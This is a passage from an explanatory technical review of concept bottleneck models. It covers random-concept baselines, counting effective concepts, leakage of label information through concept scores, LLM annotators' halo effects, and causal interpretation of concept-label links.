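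*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) measured such a curve on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It used CLIP, a network that turns images and phrases into comparable lists of 512 numbers, and scored each image by its similarity to each phrase. The random concepts were strings of one to five dictionary words, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Eight such phrases gave an accuracy of 63 percent, 32 gave 84 percent and 64 gave 90 percent. A linear classifier on all 512 numbers reached 95 percent. For 64 random directions out of 512, the theorem's bound would still be 87.5 percent of its starting value.

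### Random and real concepts compared

Wang and Paschke also ran random and real concepts side by side. They express the difference as a relative gain:

gain over random = (accuracy with real concepts − accuracy with random ones) / accuracy with random ones

The real concepts in the table come from LaBo, an earlier method in which a language model writes descriptions of each class and a program selects the most useful ones. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear classifier that uses CLIP's numbers directly.

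| Images | Concepts | Random | Real | Gain over random | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 1.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 3.6% | 77.5% |
| Human actions | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 6.9% | 95.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 1.6% | 75.3% |
| Birds | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 24.7% | 71.7% |

On CIFAR-10, a second set of real concepts, taken from a public database of general knowledge, scored 91.2 percent. Sixty strings of random words come within two points of that, so an accuracy of about 91 percent doesn't by itself show that the concepts were well chosen. On the bird dataset, though, real descriptions raised accuracy by 13 points over random words, so comparison with a random baseline can also show that meaningful concepts help.

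On four image datasets, Schmalwasser and colleagues compared random directions of the kind the theorem describes with concepts learned from a labelled image collection and with concepts scored by a vision-language model or an object detector. The learned concepts did only marginally better than an equal number of random ones. The researchers also trained a linear decoder to rebuild the activations from the random scores. Its error fell steadily as the number of scores rose, which fits the explanation that the label predictor uses the scores to recover the information it needs from the activations.

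Srivastava and colleagues also tested the birds, where Wang and Paschke had found a large gain, but the two experiments used different networks, which may matter a great deal. Using about five random combinations per species, a label predictor identified 25 percent of the birds from CLIP's activations and 69 percent from those of a network already trained on these species. Training a network to tell the species apart probably arranges its activations so that almost any few directions separate them. In the bird-trained network, random combinations even beat Label-free CBM, an established method with named concepts, which identified 54 percent.

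*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) replaced relevant concepts with strings of random letters and with vocabulary from an article on Roman law. On photographs in 100 classes, accuracy stayed above 85 percent, compared with 91 percent for a linear classifier without a bottleneck. They attribute this to the model's two linear layers. One computes the concept scores and the other computes the label from those scores, which is equivalent to using a single linear layer. If the bottleneck is wide enough, the model can therefore behave like an ordinary linear classifier whatever the concepts are.

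With a non-linear step in the layer that computes the scores, using random strings as concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points on the same photographs. But non-linearity doesn't always prevent meaningless concepts from predicting the label. The derivation by Schmalwasser and colleagues still works if every random score passes through a reversible function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, and the label predictor can undo it.

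### How much the true concepts can predict

The random baseline measures how well a predictor does with no concepts. Another test is to give the predictor only the true concept values, with no access to the network. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on the bird photographs used in much of the work on concept bottlenecks. Of three kinds of label predictor trained on the 112 yes/no attributes that an annotator had recorded for each photograph, the best identified 37.5 percent of the birds. Widely used bottleneck models exceed 70 percent with the same list of attributes, so much of their accuracy must come from something other than these recorded values.

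Saralajew and colleagues treat the 37.5 percent as the middle of a plausible range. It isn't a strict ceiling, because only one annotator looked at each photograph, annotators made mistakes, and a network's scores can represent degrees of an attribute that a yes-or-no answer can't.

Accuracy on the concepts themselves is also misleading on this dataset. Most models train on the majority-vote attributes of Koh and colleagues, which agree with the annotations of the individual photographs only 82 percent of the time. A model that matched those annotations perfectly would therefore score 82 percent on the usual test. An ordinary bottleneck model scores about 95 percent, which it can do only by recognising the species and filling in attributes that the photograph may not show.

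Saralajew and colleagues tried to find where the extra information enters by limiting how much of the photograph each feature in the network could cover, then fitting a linear predictor to the resulting concept scores.

| What each feature covers | Concept accuracy | Species identified from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| Patches of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
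| Patches of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| Patches of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores are about as informative as the true attributes, although the model still gets nine in ten attributes right. So most of the additional accuracy in the top row seems to come from the wider view of the bird and its surroundings. The smaller patches also make the attributes harder to recognise, and Saralajew and colleagues caution that changing the network may alter more than patch size. When they trained the 33-pixel model on the species and the attributes together, species accuracy rose from 43 to 55 percent, while concept accuracy fell from 90 to 71 percent.

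### Counting effective concepts

Random combinations do well when there are many of them, so an obvious remedy is to limit the number. Srivastava and colleagues propose counting the number of effective concepts, or NEC, which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each label:

NEC = (number of non-zero weights in the label predictor) / (number of labels)

"VLG-CBM: Training Concept Bottleneck Models with Vision-Language Guidance" recommends comparing models at a number of effective concepts (NEC) of 5, because a person can check five concepts per decision. The next table shows accuracies at that setting, including those of VLG-CBM, which uses an object detector to identify the concepts in a photograph.

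| Network and images | Random | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CLIP, birds | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Bird-trained network, birds | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet-trained network, ImageNet | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |

On CIFAR-10, real concepts beat meaningless ones by 16 to 21 percentage points with five concepts per label, compared with about two points with 60 concepts in the experiment by Wang and Paschke. An accuracy of 88 percent with five concepts per label is therefore much better evidence than 91 percent with 60 that the concepts' meaning matters.

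The limit has to apply to the predictor itself. Listing the five largest contributions of an unrestricted model doesn't have the same effect. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per species in three earlier models, between 49 and 98 percent of the predictions changed.

NEC counts concepts per label, so the total can still be large. With 200 bird species, an NEC of 5 allows 1,000 non-zero weights, which the random baseline could spread over 512 combinations. This may partly explain why the baseline did so well on the bird-trained network. The same NEC restricts a text classifier with two labels much more tightly, to at most ten concepts in all.

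### Reporting the gain over random concepts

We can't tell from a concept set's small size alone how well random concepts would have predicted the label, because that depends on the network and the task. Tapli and colleagues argue that comparing relevant and irrelevant concepts should be standard practice. The relative gain defined above expresses this comparison as one number, but it should be used with some care.

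Wang and Paschke designed a model to make random concepts less useful. Its label predictor is a tree that might first separate animals from vehicles and then distinguish kinds of animal, with a few concepts at each branching point. On CIFAR-10, again with 60 concepts in total, the tree reached 91.6 percent accuracy with real concepts and 76.5 percent with random ones. The gain over random concepts rose from 1.9 to 19.8 percent. Almost all of that increase came from lower accuracy with random concepts, since accuracy with real concepts was less than a point higher than LaBo's.

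The real concepts had a further advantage because a program had selected the ones that best predicted the classes. In a separate test of the tree, real concepts picked at random from the candidate list gave only 81.3 percent. The two tests had slightly different settings, but the comparison suggests that about five of the fifteen points came from using phrases about the right subject and the other ten from selection. To isolate the value of meaningful concepts, a researcher would have to select random concepts in the same way from an equally long list. For AnyBottle's 94 features, that means running the same search on a large dictionary of random directions.

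A small set of random phrases also needs to be drawn several times, because a single draw that happens to predict poorly can make five or ten real concepts look better than they are. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy across three runs was four points with eight random phrases and 0.3 points with 64.

### Why a small set doesn't validate the names

Passing these tests shows that the chosen scores predict the label better than arbitrary ones do, but the names could still be wrong. In the extreme case, a bottleneck could use the classifier's output as its only score and mislabel it "friendly staff". It would still pass, with the fewest possible concepts, perfect accuracy on the model's labels and a large gain over a random direction.

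Schmalwasser and colleagues used artificial images with known concepts to show how poorly concept scores can match their names. Each image shows one object with a shape, a colour and a texture, and there are 36 classes. A bottleneck trained by the VLG-CBM method classified almost all of the images correctly. They then replaced its label predictor with the rule that gives the correct class when the concept scores are right, and accuracy fell to 4 percent, barely above the 3 percent expected from guessing. The object detector had been trained on natural photographs and often failed to recognise plain geometric shapes, so it supplied wrong concept labels when the bottleneck was trained. The original label predictor was still accurate because it had been fitted to the resulting wrong scores.

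The bird audit found a similar problem in the model limited to 33-pixel patches. After training on the majority-vote attributes, its scores for body, wing and tail concepts depended mostly on the bird's head. The head is a good guide to the species, and the species determines every attribute in that training data, so a wing score can be accurate and useful while responding to the head. Training on the annotations of individual photographs reduced this reliance on the head.

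### What carries over to text

The theorem applies unchanged to any concept score that is a linear combination of a language model's activations, such as the score from a probe or from a direction computed as a difference of averages. It also covers some scores that seem to come from the text alone. For example, the embedding scores in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* are linear combinations of one list of numbers per text, like the CLIP scores, so a predictor might do nearly as well with irrelevant descriptions.

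A fine-tuned BERT is probably more like the bird-trained network than like CLIP, because training has already arranged its top hidden states by label. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, ten directions from principal component analysis, which uses neither labels nor names, preserved nearly all of such a model's labels. If the hidden states vary little outside those ten directions, somewhat more than ten random combinations should preserve nearly as many labels. We would then learn little about ten named concepts from a recovery accuracy close to 100 percent.

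Yes/no scores that a person or a language model assigns after reading the text should be compared with answers to irrelevant questions, not with random combinations of the activations, because the scores aren't computed from the activations. Four questions about Roman law would get the answer "no" for nearly every restaurant review, so a predictor using those answers could hardly do better than always guessing the more common label. Meaningless concepts are much less likely to predict the label well when there are a few yes/no scores than when there are many continuous ones.

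The numbers from the image experiments don't apply to text. The two-point gap at 60 concepts depends on the ten classes and on CLIP's activations, and a sentiment classifier with two labels has a different baseline however many concepts are used. The image experiments also measure accuracy on true labels rather than the classifier's own labels. The classifier's label is an exact function of its activations, so random combinations that recover enough of the activations can reproduce the label even when it is wrong.

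## Can a concept score carry label information that the concept itself lacks?

A concept score can measure its concept correctly on every text and still contain information about the label that the concept does not. Researchers call this leakage. A label predictor can use the extra information, so its accuracy may come partly from leakage rather than from the concepts.

### A correct score that gives away the label

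Suppose every restaurant review in a dataset mentions the service, and half of the reviews are positive. The concept "mentions the service" is true of every review, so it can't help predict the label. Now suppose a network gives this concept a score of 0.9 in positive reviews and 0.7 in negative ones. Both scores are above 0.5, so the network is right about the concept every time. But a label predictor that answers "positive" whenever the score is above 0.8 gets every label right. If the scores are first rounded to 0 or 1, every review gets a 1 and the predictor can only guess.

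Joint training, which minimises label error and concept error together, favours scores like these. The usual penalty for a concept that is present is the negative logarithm of its score, which is about 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and 0.36 for 0.7. Lowering the score of the negative reviews from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore raises the average concept error by about 0.13, but it can reduce the label error from 0.69, the penalty for guessing, to nearly zero. This lowers the combined error unless λ, the weight on concept error, is above about 5.5. Even then, the network can use a narrower gap, such as scores of 0.99 and 0.97, which adds only 0.01 to the concept error and separates the labels just as well if the label predictor has larger weights.

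### Three measures of leakage

The simplest measure is the information that a soft score adds about the label Y once the hard score is known:

I(Y; soft score | hard score)

In the example, the measure equals 1 bit, which is all of the label's uncertainty. To estimate it, a researcher can group the texts by hard score, estimate how much the soft score reveals about the label within each group, and average the results, weighted by group size. The estimate doesn't require true concept values, but it can't detect leakage already in the hard scores.

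Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare each score with the true concept instead. Task leakage is the amount by which a score tells more about the label than the concept does:

task leakage = max(0, [I(score; Y) − I(concept; Y)] / H(Y))

Dividing by H(Y), the uncertainty of the label, puts the result between 0 and 1. The service score above has a task leakage of 1. Inter-concept leakage is the amount by which two scores tell more about each other than the two concepts do:

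inter-concept leakage = max(0, I(scoreᵢ; scoreⱼ) / √(H(scoreᵢ) H(scoreⱼ)) − I(conceptᵢ; conceptⱼ) / √(H(conceptᵢ) H(conceptⱼ)))

A variant that Espinosa Zarlenga uses compares a score with the true value of the other concept.

Both kinds can occur at once. The earlier classifier labels a review "mixed" if exactly one of the food and the service is good. A logistic regression on the true concept values predicts this label no better than guessing, but one on the invented scores in this table does better.

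| Food | Service | Label | "Good food" score | "Good service" score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Consistent | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Good | Bad | Mixed | 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.40 |
| Bad | Good | Mixed | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| Bad | Bad | Consistent | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, yet a linear predictor that answers "mixed" when the scores sum to more than 1.25 is always right. Each score differs across the four combinations, so either one alone determines both the label and the other concept. Task leakage and inter-concept leakage are both 1, although the true concepts are independent and neither alone gives any information about the label.

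For hard scores, a researcher can calculate these quantities by counting. Soft scores require an estimate of how densely the values are spread. Parisini and colleagues use a method based on the distances between neighbouring data points. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, draw smooth curves through the scores instead and calculate

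estimated information = average of log (density of the score among texts with the same label / density among all texts)

In the service example, a score of 0.9 is twice as common among positive reviews as among all reviews, and a score of 0.7 is also twice as common among negative reviews as among all reviews. The base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1, so the estimate is 1 bit.

Task leakage compares how much information a concept and its score each contain about the label, but not whether that information is the same, so it can miss a leak. Suppose the concept and its score each match the label on 90 percent of texts, but their mismatches are independent. Each contains 0.53 bits about the label, so the measured leakage is zero. Someone who knows the true concept would still learn 0.21 bits more about the label from the score.

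The measure also considers one score at a time. One score could be shifted slightly up or down at random, and another could be shifted in the same direction as the first in positive reviews and in the opposite direction in negative ones. The two shifts together determine the label, but neither does alone.

### Leakage in trained models

In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues examined saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect a score. According to Espinosa Zarlenga, they showed that an accurate concept score may still depend on features unrelated to its concept. Mahinpei and colleagues then showed, in the same year, that soft scores can give a label predictor information about other concepts or the label.

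Early work also tested for leakage by keeping only concepts known to be irrelevant to the label, as Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) describe in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* If the scores of these concepts still predict the label, the scores must contain information about the label that the concepts lack.

Parisini and colleagues used tabular and image data to study how leakage depends on the model's design. In one task, the label was positive if at least one of two concepts was present. When λ was 1, the scores for the first concept were about as accurate as those of a hard bottleneck, but they also varied with the label and the other concept. When λ was 0.01, the scores were distributed more like the label than like the concept.

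Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to show that concept scores carry extra label information. Parisini and colleagues had two models for images of simple 3D shapes, with λ at 0.1 and 0.01, that both had 100 percent accuracy on the concepts and the label. They then replaced the scores with the true concept values and compared each model with a label predictor trained on those values. The model with λ at 0.1 was as accurate as that predictor, but the model with λ at 0.01 was 67 percentage points less accurate. Its label predictor evidently depended on something in the scores that the true values lacked.

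Across eight datasets, some of them versions of the same data, the correlation between task leakage and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation for inter-concept leakage was usually lower.

They identify four design choices that increase leakage:

- **Too little weight on the concepts.** Raising λ reduced leakage but did not remove it, as the narrow gap between 0.99 and 0.97 would suggest. Above about 10, the models often learned the label poorly or leaked more.
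- **Scores with too much room.** Soft scores can store more than a yes/no concept needs. Unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities, even at high λ.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing a large share of the concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **A label predictor that is too simple.** When the label was a non-linear function of the concepts, a linear predictor led to more leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. The scores in the "mixed" example show how this can happen.

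A developer can check for missing concepts and an overly simple predictor before training the network. Parisini and colleagues recommend fitting several label predictors, from linear to more flexible, to the true concept values. If only the flexible ones predict the label well, a linear predictor is too simple. If none do, the concept set is probably incomplete.

### When a machine supplies the concept labels

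Debole and colleagues asked whether leakage gets worse when vision-language models replace human annotators. Their measure, LEAK, extends the test with irrelevant concepts. They sort the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They fit one linear classifier to the true values of the first concept and another to the model's scores for it, then repeat this with the first two concepts, the first three and so on. LEAK is the average gain in F1 from using the model's scores instead of the true values, divided by the average gain that was possible. Cases where the true values do better count as zero gain.

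Suppose the four restaurant concepts give F1s of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 with true values, and 0.8, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.9 with model scores. Using model scores raises F1 by 0.175 on average, and the largest possible average increase is 0.325, so LEAK is 0.175/0.325, or about 0.54.

| Source of the concept labels | Faces | Birds | 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference annotations | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
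| Yes/no answers from a vision-language model | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Image–text similarity (LaBo) | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Image–text similarity (Label-free CBM) | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Object detector (VLG-CBM) | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The face task was to predict a celebrity's gender from 39 other attributes. All five models had an F1 of at least 0.95, so their label accuracy didn't show how their leakage differed.

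A low LEAK value can have causes other than clean scores. On the shapes, VLG-CBM had a LEAK of 0.06, but its label predictions were close to random, so its scores contained little useful information of any kind. On the birds, the true attributes are already enough to infer the species, which leaves little room for a model's scores to do better.

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) tested leakage more directly with images of invented robots, whose true concepts and labeling rule are known. For one of its three automated concept sets, CLIP was used to label each training image for twelve concepts, and a bottleneck trained on those concept labels classified 72 percent of the robots correctly. Replacing all of its concept scores with the correct values lowered its accuracy to 54 percent. With the right concepts and correct training labels, the same kind of correction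 raised accuracy from 84.5 to 92 percent.

Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced each score with the model's own yes-or-no prediction for that concept, using a threshold of 0.5. This changed none of the concept predictions, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. They conclude that the models relied on leakage.

The test is close to the service example, but part of the drop may occur because the label predictor was not fitted to the new score values. Suppose a concept's scores are always 0.45 or 0.55 and the label predictor gives it a weight of 20. The concept can then change the predictor's sum by 2. After the cut, the scores are 0 or 1, so the concept changes the sum by 20 and outweighs every other concept, even though no label information has leaked. Fitting a new label predictor to the cut scores would rule out this explanation.

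### Leakage in text classifiers

Moreau and colleagues measured leakage on text by classifying AG News articles with CLIP's text encoder and comparing several ways of training the bottleneck. CT-CBM, by Bhan and colleagues, adds concepts until a direct path from the hidden state no longer helps. Moreau and colleagues propose f-CBM, which penalizes task leakage during training and replaces the linear label predictor with one that can fit a curve for each concept.

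| Model | Accuracy | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | 90.6% | – | – |
| Independent training | 86.6% | 0.028 | 0.005 |
| Label-free CBM | 91.0% | 0.212 | 0.050 |
| CT-CBM | 91.0% | 0.244 | 0.059 |
| f-CBM | 90.6% | 0.005 | 0.006 |

AG News has four equally common labels, so H(Y) is 2 bits, and a task leakage of 0.244 means that the average CT-CBM score contains about half a bit more information about the topic than the annotated concept does. On DBpedia's encyclopedia entries, task leakage was 0.448 for CT-CBM and 0.003 for f-CBM, though the two models had almost the same accuracy.

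CT-CBM's direct path is a remedy that Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022. The path is meant to carry the label information that the concepts lack, which should keep that information out of the concept scores. CT-CBM removes the path after training, but its scores still leaked heavily in this test, so a temporary direct path does not reliably prevent leakage.

Independent training avoids most of the leakage because the label predictor never influences the scores, but here it lowered accuracy by four points. The penalty in f-CBM seems to reduce leakage even further without lowering accuracy. This result calls for some caution because the method trains against nearly the same quantity that the table reports. That quantity is also computed for one score at a time, so combinations of scores may still carry some label information. The additional accuracy may come from this remaining information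 or from the more flexible label predictor, and Moreau and colleagues don't separate the two explanations on this dataset.

There is other evidence that the penalty works. On a collection of news articles with photographs, the score for "athletic performance" at first differed between articles about food, music and technology, for no good reason. Later in training, these differences had almost disappeared. On the same data, f-CBM was the only one of the four methods that consistently became more accurate as correct concept values replaced its scores.

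The "true" concept values for AG News came from the earlier work on CT-CBM, in which a language model annotated the articles. If its annotations contained information about the topic beyond the concepts, the measured leakage would not include it.

### An annotator that can guess the label

A language model that scores concepts usually reads the whole text, so it can often infer the label, and the inferred label may influence every concept score. Human raters similarly tend to let an overall impression affect their ratings of specific qualities, which is known as the halo effect.

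Suppose that half of 100 reviews are positive, and that 60 of the 100 discuss the service. In 42 of those 60, the opinion of the service matches the label. A predictor given the true concept values gets those 42 right and guesses on the 40 reviews that don't mention the service, for a total of about 62. If the annotator instead fills the gaps by marking the service as good in positive reviews and bad in negative ones, the predictor gets 82 right. The additional 20 come entirely from the annotator's impression of the review.

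These scores are already hard, so cutting them at 0.5 changes nothing, and I(Y; soft score | hard score) is zero. Parisini and colleagues treat hard bottlenecks as free of leakage by construction, but this assumes the concept labels are sound. A comparison with careful human scores would reveal leakage caused by unsound concept labels. In the restaurant data, it would show whether ChatGPT's disagreements with the human scores tend to match the label.

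The same problem affects predictions of an accurate classifier's labels, because most of those labels match the true ones. When one language model provides both the criterion scores and the verdict, as in tests of schematic adherence, its impression of the input can influence both.

Scoring each criterion in a separate request seems an obvious remedy. When Feuer and colleagues tried this, the results changed, which suggests that scores given together influence one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) made the comparison on a larger scale. Three language models judged 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, once with each criterion separately and once with the whole rubric together.

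The choice made little difference to the main results. Either way, the judges agreed with one another more than with human raters on all seven sets of graded criteria. They also repeated about 96 percent of Jev's most confident errors, when about half would have matched if the errors were independent. Jev is a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

The study measured accuracy and shared errors, not whether an overall impression influenced each score. A shared halo effect could make the judges agree with one another, but so could rating conventions that the human raters knew and the judges did not. Separate requests may not prevent a halo effect, because the judge still reads the whole text each time and can form the same impression.

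The rewritten reviews in CEBaB would allow a more direct test. A language model could score the service in a review and in a rewrite that changes only the food from good to bad. If the service score tends to fall, the model's assessment of the food or of the whole review has influenced it. The crowdworkers' scores for the same pairs would show how large the effect is in people.

An annotator could also receive only the sentences about the service, with "not mentioned" as a possible answer. This resembles the bird experiment that limited each feature to a small patch of the photograph. Restricting the text this way would remove most clues to the label, though a sentence such as "the rude waiter ruined our evening" would still reveal much about it.

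### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, so the information they leave out, such as a complaint about the bill, has to reach the label predictor some other way.

He calls leakage benign if each concept's representation has two parts, one for the concept and a remainder Rᵢ, that meet two conditions. The first is sufficiency:

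I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Here R is all the remainders together, C is the true concepts, and X is the input. The remainders must contain whatever the input reveals about the label beyond the concepts, such as the complaint about the bill. The second condition, localization, requires the concept part of each representation to add as much information about the label as the true concept would. Changing the service part then has the effect that a change in service should have, without changing the complaint about the bill.

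To encourage this, he adds a term to the training that measures the label error after every concept has been set to its true value. With a flexible enough label predictor, the lowest error this term can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so reducing the error means putting more of the missing information into the remainders. The derivation assumes that the concept parts and the remainders are already separate. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training will produce that separation because networks tend to learn simple solutions.

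He tested the idea on the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. One model had 500 unnamed units in addition to the 22 concept scores. With the new training term, it identified 73 percent of the birds, compared with 48 percent for an independently trained bottleneck without the extra units. The two models' concept scores were almost equally accurate, and correcting the first model's scores improved its predictions. A model with an incomplete concept set can therefore have high accuracy and still benefit from corrections.

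The result may not extend to unfamiliar inputs. In one of the robot experiments by Skirzyński and colleagues, 40 percent of the test images showed types of foot that were missing from the training data and the concept list. One leaky model represented each concept as a list of numbers, and these lists encoded the missing foot shape. A probe trained on the new types recovered it with 99 percent accuracy, but one trained on the familiar types reached only 30 to 90 percent. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model did not outperform an ordinary network.

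Corrections can succeed because of leakage. The models that represent concepts as lists of numbers have one list for "present" and another for "absent", and a correction selects the right one. Parisini and colleagues found that on two of five datasets, including the bird dataset, the list matching the true concept contained more label information than the other. On those datasets, a correction may help because it selects the more informative list, regardless of what the concept means. This doesn't apply to the model with 500 extra units, which represents each concept as a single number.

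The defence is weaker on explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that nobody can fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concept scores, but he says the same of any model with an incomplete concept set. This is true of explaining why a bird belongs to its species, but not of explaining the model's answer. A hard bottleneck without leakage computes its label from the listed concept values alone, so a reader who knows those values and the weights can work out the model's answer exactly, even when it is wrong.

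He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five belonged to the same concepts, compared with 4.5 for two independently trained models. The leaky model's largest weights are therefore on much the same concepts, but this comparison doesn't measure the combined influence of the 500 unnamed units. If five concepts each add 1 to a species' score and 500 units each add 0.02, the units contribute twice as much in total, though none of their weights is among the five largest.

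The two accuracies also imply that the leaky model and the independent one give different answers for at least a quarter of the birds. A predictor fitted to imitate the leaky model from its 22 concept scores might match it more often, and how often it did would show how well those concepts explain the model's answers. This check is easy when the extra information has its own units, because a researcher can leave them out. In the service example, the label information is in the concept score itself, so a researcher would have to cut or otherwise clean the score first.

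## Does a concept that predicts the label have to cause it?

A concept can predict a label without causing it. It may influence the label, share a cause with it, or stand in for a cause that the researcher measured badly, and the accuracy can be the same in all three cases. "Cause" also has several meanings here. If the concept is bad service in a restaurant review, changing it could mean changing the service itself, what the review says about it, the model's activations, or the concept's entry in the list of scores.

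### Four causal claims

The table separates four claims about the concept "complains about the service".

| Where the change happens | Causal claim | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| In the world | Bad service makes customers give fewer stars | An experiment that varies the service, or ordinary ratings plus assumptions about everything else that affects them |
| In the text | Adding a complaint about the service changes the model's answer | Pairs of texts that differ only in the complaint, with the model's answer to each |
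| In the activations | Changing the model's internal representation of the complaint changes its answer | Access to the activations and a way to edit that representation while the model runs |
| In the score | Changing the service score changes the label predictor's output | The label predictor |

A researcher needs only concept scores and labels for the same texts to measure how accurately the concepts predict the label. These data can't establish the claims about the world, the text or the activations. For a logistic regression, the claim about the score is easy to check because it is true whenever the concept's weight isn't zero.

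Each claim can be true while others are false. For example, the earlier classifier labels every long review negative. Adding a complaint about the waiter makes a review longer and can change its label, so the claim about the text is true. The claim about the activations is false, because the classifier responds only to length. If dissatisfied customers write more, a logistic regression fitted to the classifier's labels will give the service score some weight, so the claim about the score is also true. None of this is evidence about whether bad service lowers a restaurant's star rating.

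Even the crowdworkers' rewrites in the restaurant data support only claims about texts, because they measure how a description affects a reader's rating. A polite waiter could have a larger or smaller effect on a diner's rating than a description of one has on a reader's.

### A better predictor that causes nothing

Suppose a model labels a review positive exactly when the reviewer liked the food. The annotator who scores this concept makes random mistakes on 20 percent of reviews. Reviewers who liked the food usually also say they plan to return, and this second concept matches the first in 90 percent of reviews. A keyword search can record the second concept without error, but the model does not use it.

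If the annotator's mistakes are unrelated to the mismatches between the two concepts, 100 reviews divide as follows.

| Food score | Plan to return | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Matches the model's answer | 72 |
| Right | Doesn't match | 8 |
| Wrong | Matches | 18 |
| Wrong | Doesn't match | 2 |

The food score predicts the model's answer correctly in 80 reviews and the plan to return does so in 90, although only the food affects the answer. Using both scores doesn't help, because the plan to return is right in 18 of the 26 reviews where they disagree. The best predictor therefore always follows the plan to return and still gets 90 right.

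The weights of a logistic regression are also misleading about which concept has more influence. If both labels are equally common and each score is +1 or −1, the weights are ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for the food and ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for the plan to return. But removing the plan to return from a review would never change the model's answer, while rewriting the opinion of the food would always change it.

An error rate of 20 percent is realistic, since ChatGPT disagreed with the human scores for the restaurant concepts at least that often. A majority vote of five annotators with independent errors would be right on 94 percent of reviews, which is accurate enough to restore the right order, with the food predicting the label better than the plan to return. A majority vote of three would be right on only 89.6 percent.

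New data can also reveal the problem. If customers in another city seldom say whether they will return, that concept might match the model's answer only 60 percent of the time, while the food score still matches it 80 percent of the time.

### Hidden common causes

Measurement error makes a real cause look weaker, whereas confounding can make a variable with no effect look like a cause. Confounding occurs when a third factor influences two variables, so that they vary together even though neither affects the other. For example, a competent manager hires good cooks and polite waiters, so reviews that praise the food also tend to praise the service. The service score will then help predict the answers of a model that responds only to food.

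Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, looked for confounding between photographs and concept scores in the bird dataset, using its full list of 312 attributes. In their causal account, a bird's species determines its attributes, and the attributes determine what the photograph shows. The label therefore causes the concepts, although a bottleneck model computes the label from the concepts. Bahadori and Heckerman still fit their model from concepts to label, because the statistical strength of a link is the same in both directions. For the same reason, high accuracy can't show whether the concepts cause the label or the label causes the concepts.

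They predicted each attribute once from the photograph, using a neural network, and once from the species, using its average annotation. For 112 attributes, the prediction from the photograph was more accurate. This may be partly due to noise, because individual birds and annotations vary within a species. Something hidden, such as the light, may also affect both the photograph and the annotator's judgment. The attributes with the largest gaps all concerned colour, which depends heavily on the surroundings. One annotator was certain that a Pelagic cormorant had a green back and a green upper tail, apparently because of reflections. The species averages for those two attributes are 0.12 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

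To remove such errors, Bahadori and Heckerman treat an annotated concept c as the sum of a part that depends on the species y, a part that depends on the hidden context u, and noise:

c = f(y) + h(u) + noise

If the context is independent of the species, averaging over all photographs of a species turns the last two terms into a constant:

average of c for species y = f(y) + constant

They train the network to predict these averages instead of the individual annotations, then fit the label predictor to its output. For the cormorant, the new scores were 0.11 and 0.16. The correct species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3 percent of photographs, up from 39.5 percent.

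That gain is weak evidence that the method removed confounding. A species average depends only on the label, so training on averages leaks label information into the scores, which would raise accuracy even without any confounding. The independence assumption is also doubtful. People photograph cormorants near water more often than they photograph crows there, so averaging would leave the influence of the water in the scores.

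In simulated data, where the true concepts are known, the method recovered them better than ordinary training did. The simulations also showed that the bias from confounding doesn't disappear with more examples, because a larger dataset just gives a more precise estimate of the same misleading relationship.

### Predicting a judge without describing the judge

Psychologists faced this problem long before anyone fitted label predictors to language models. In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Hoffman (1960) proposed to describe how clinicians judge patients by fitting a weighted sum of the information they receive, such as test scores. He defined "mental process" only as a mathematical relationship between information and judgment, so a formula could count as an adequate description if it predicted the judgments well, regardless of what the clinician was thinking.

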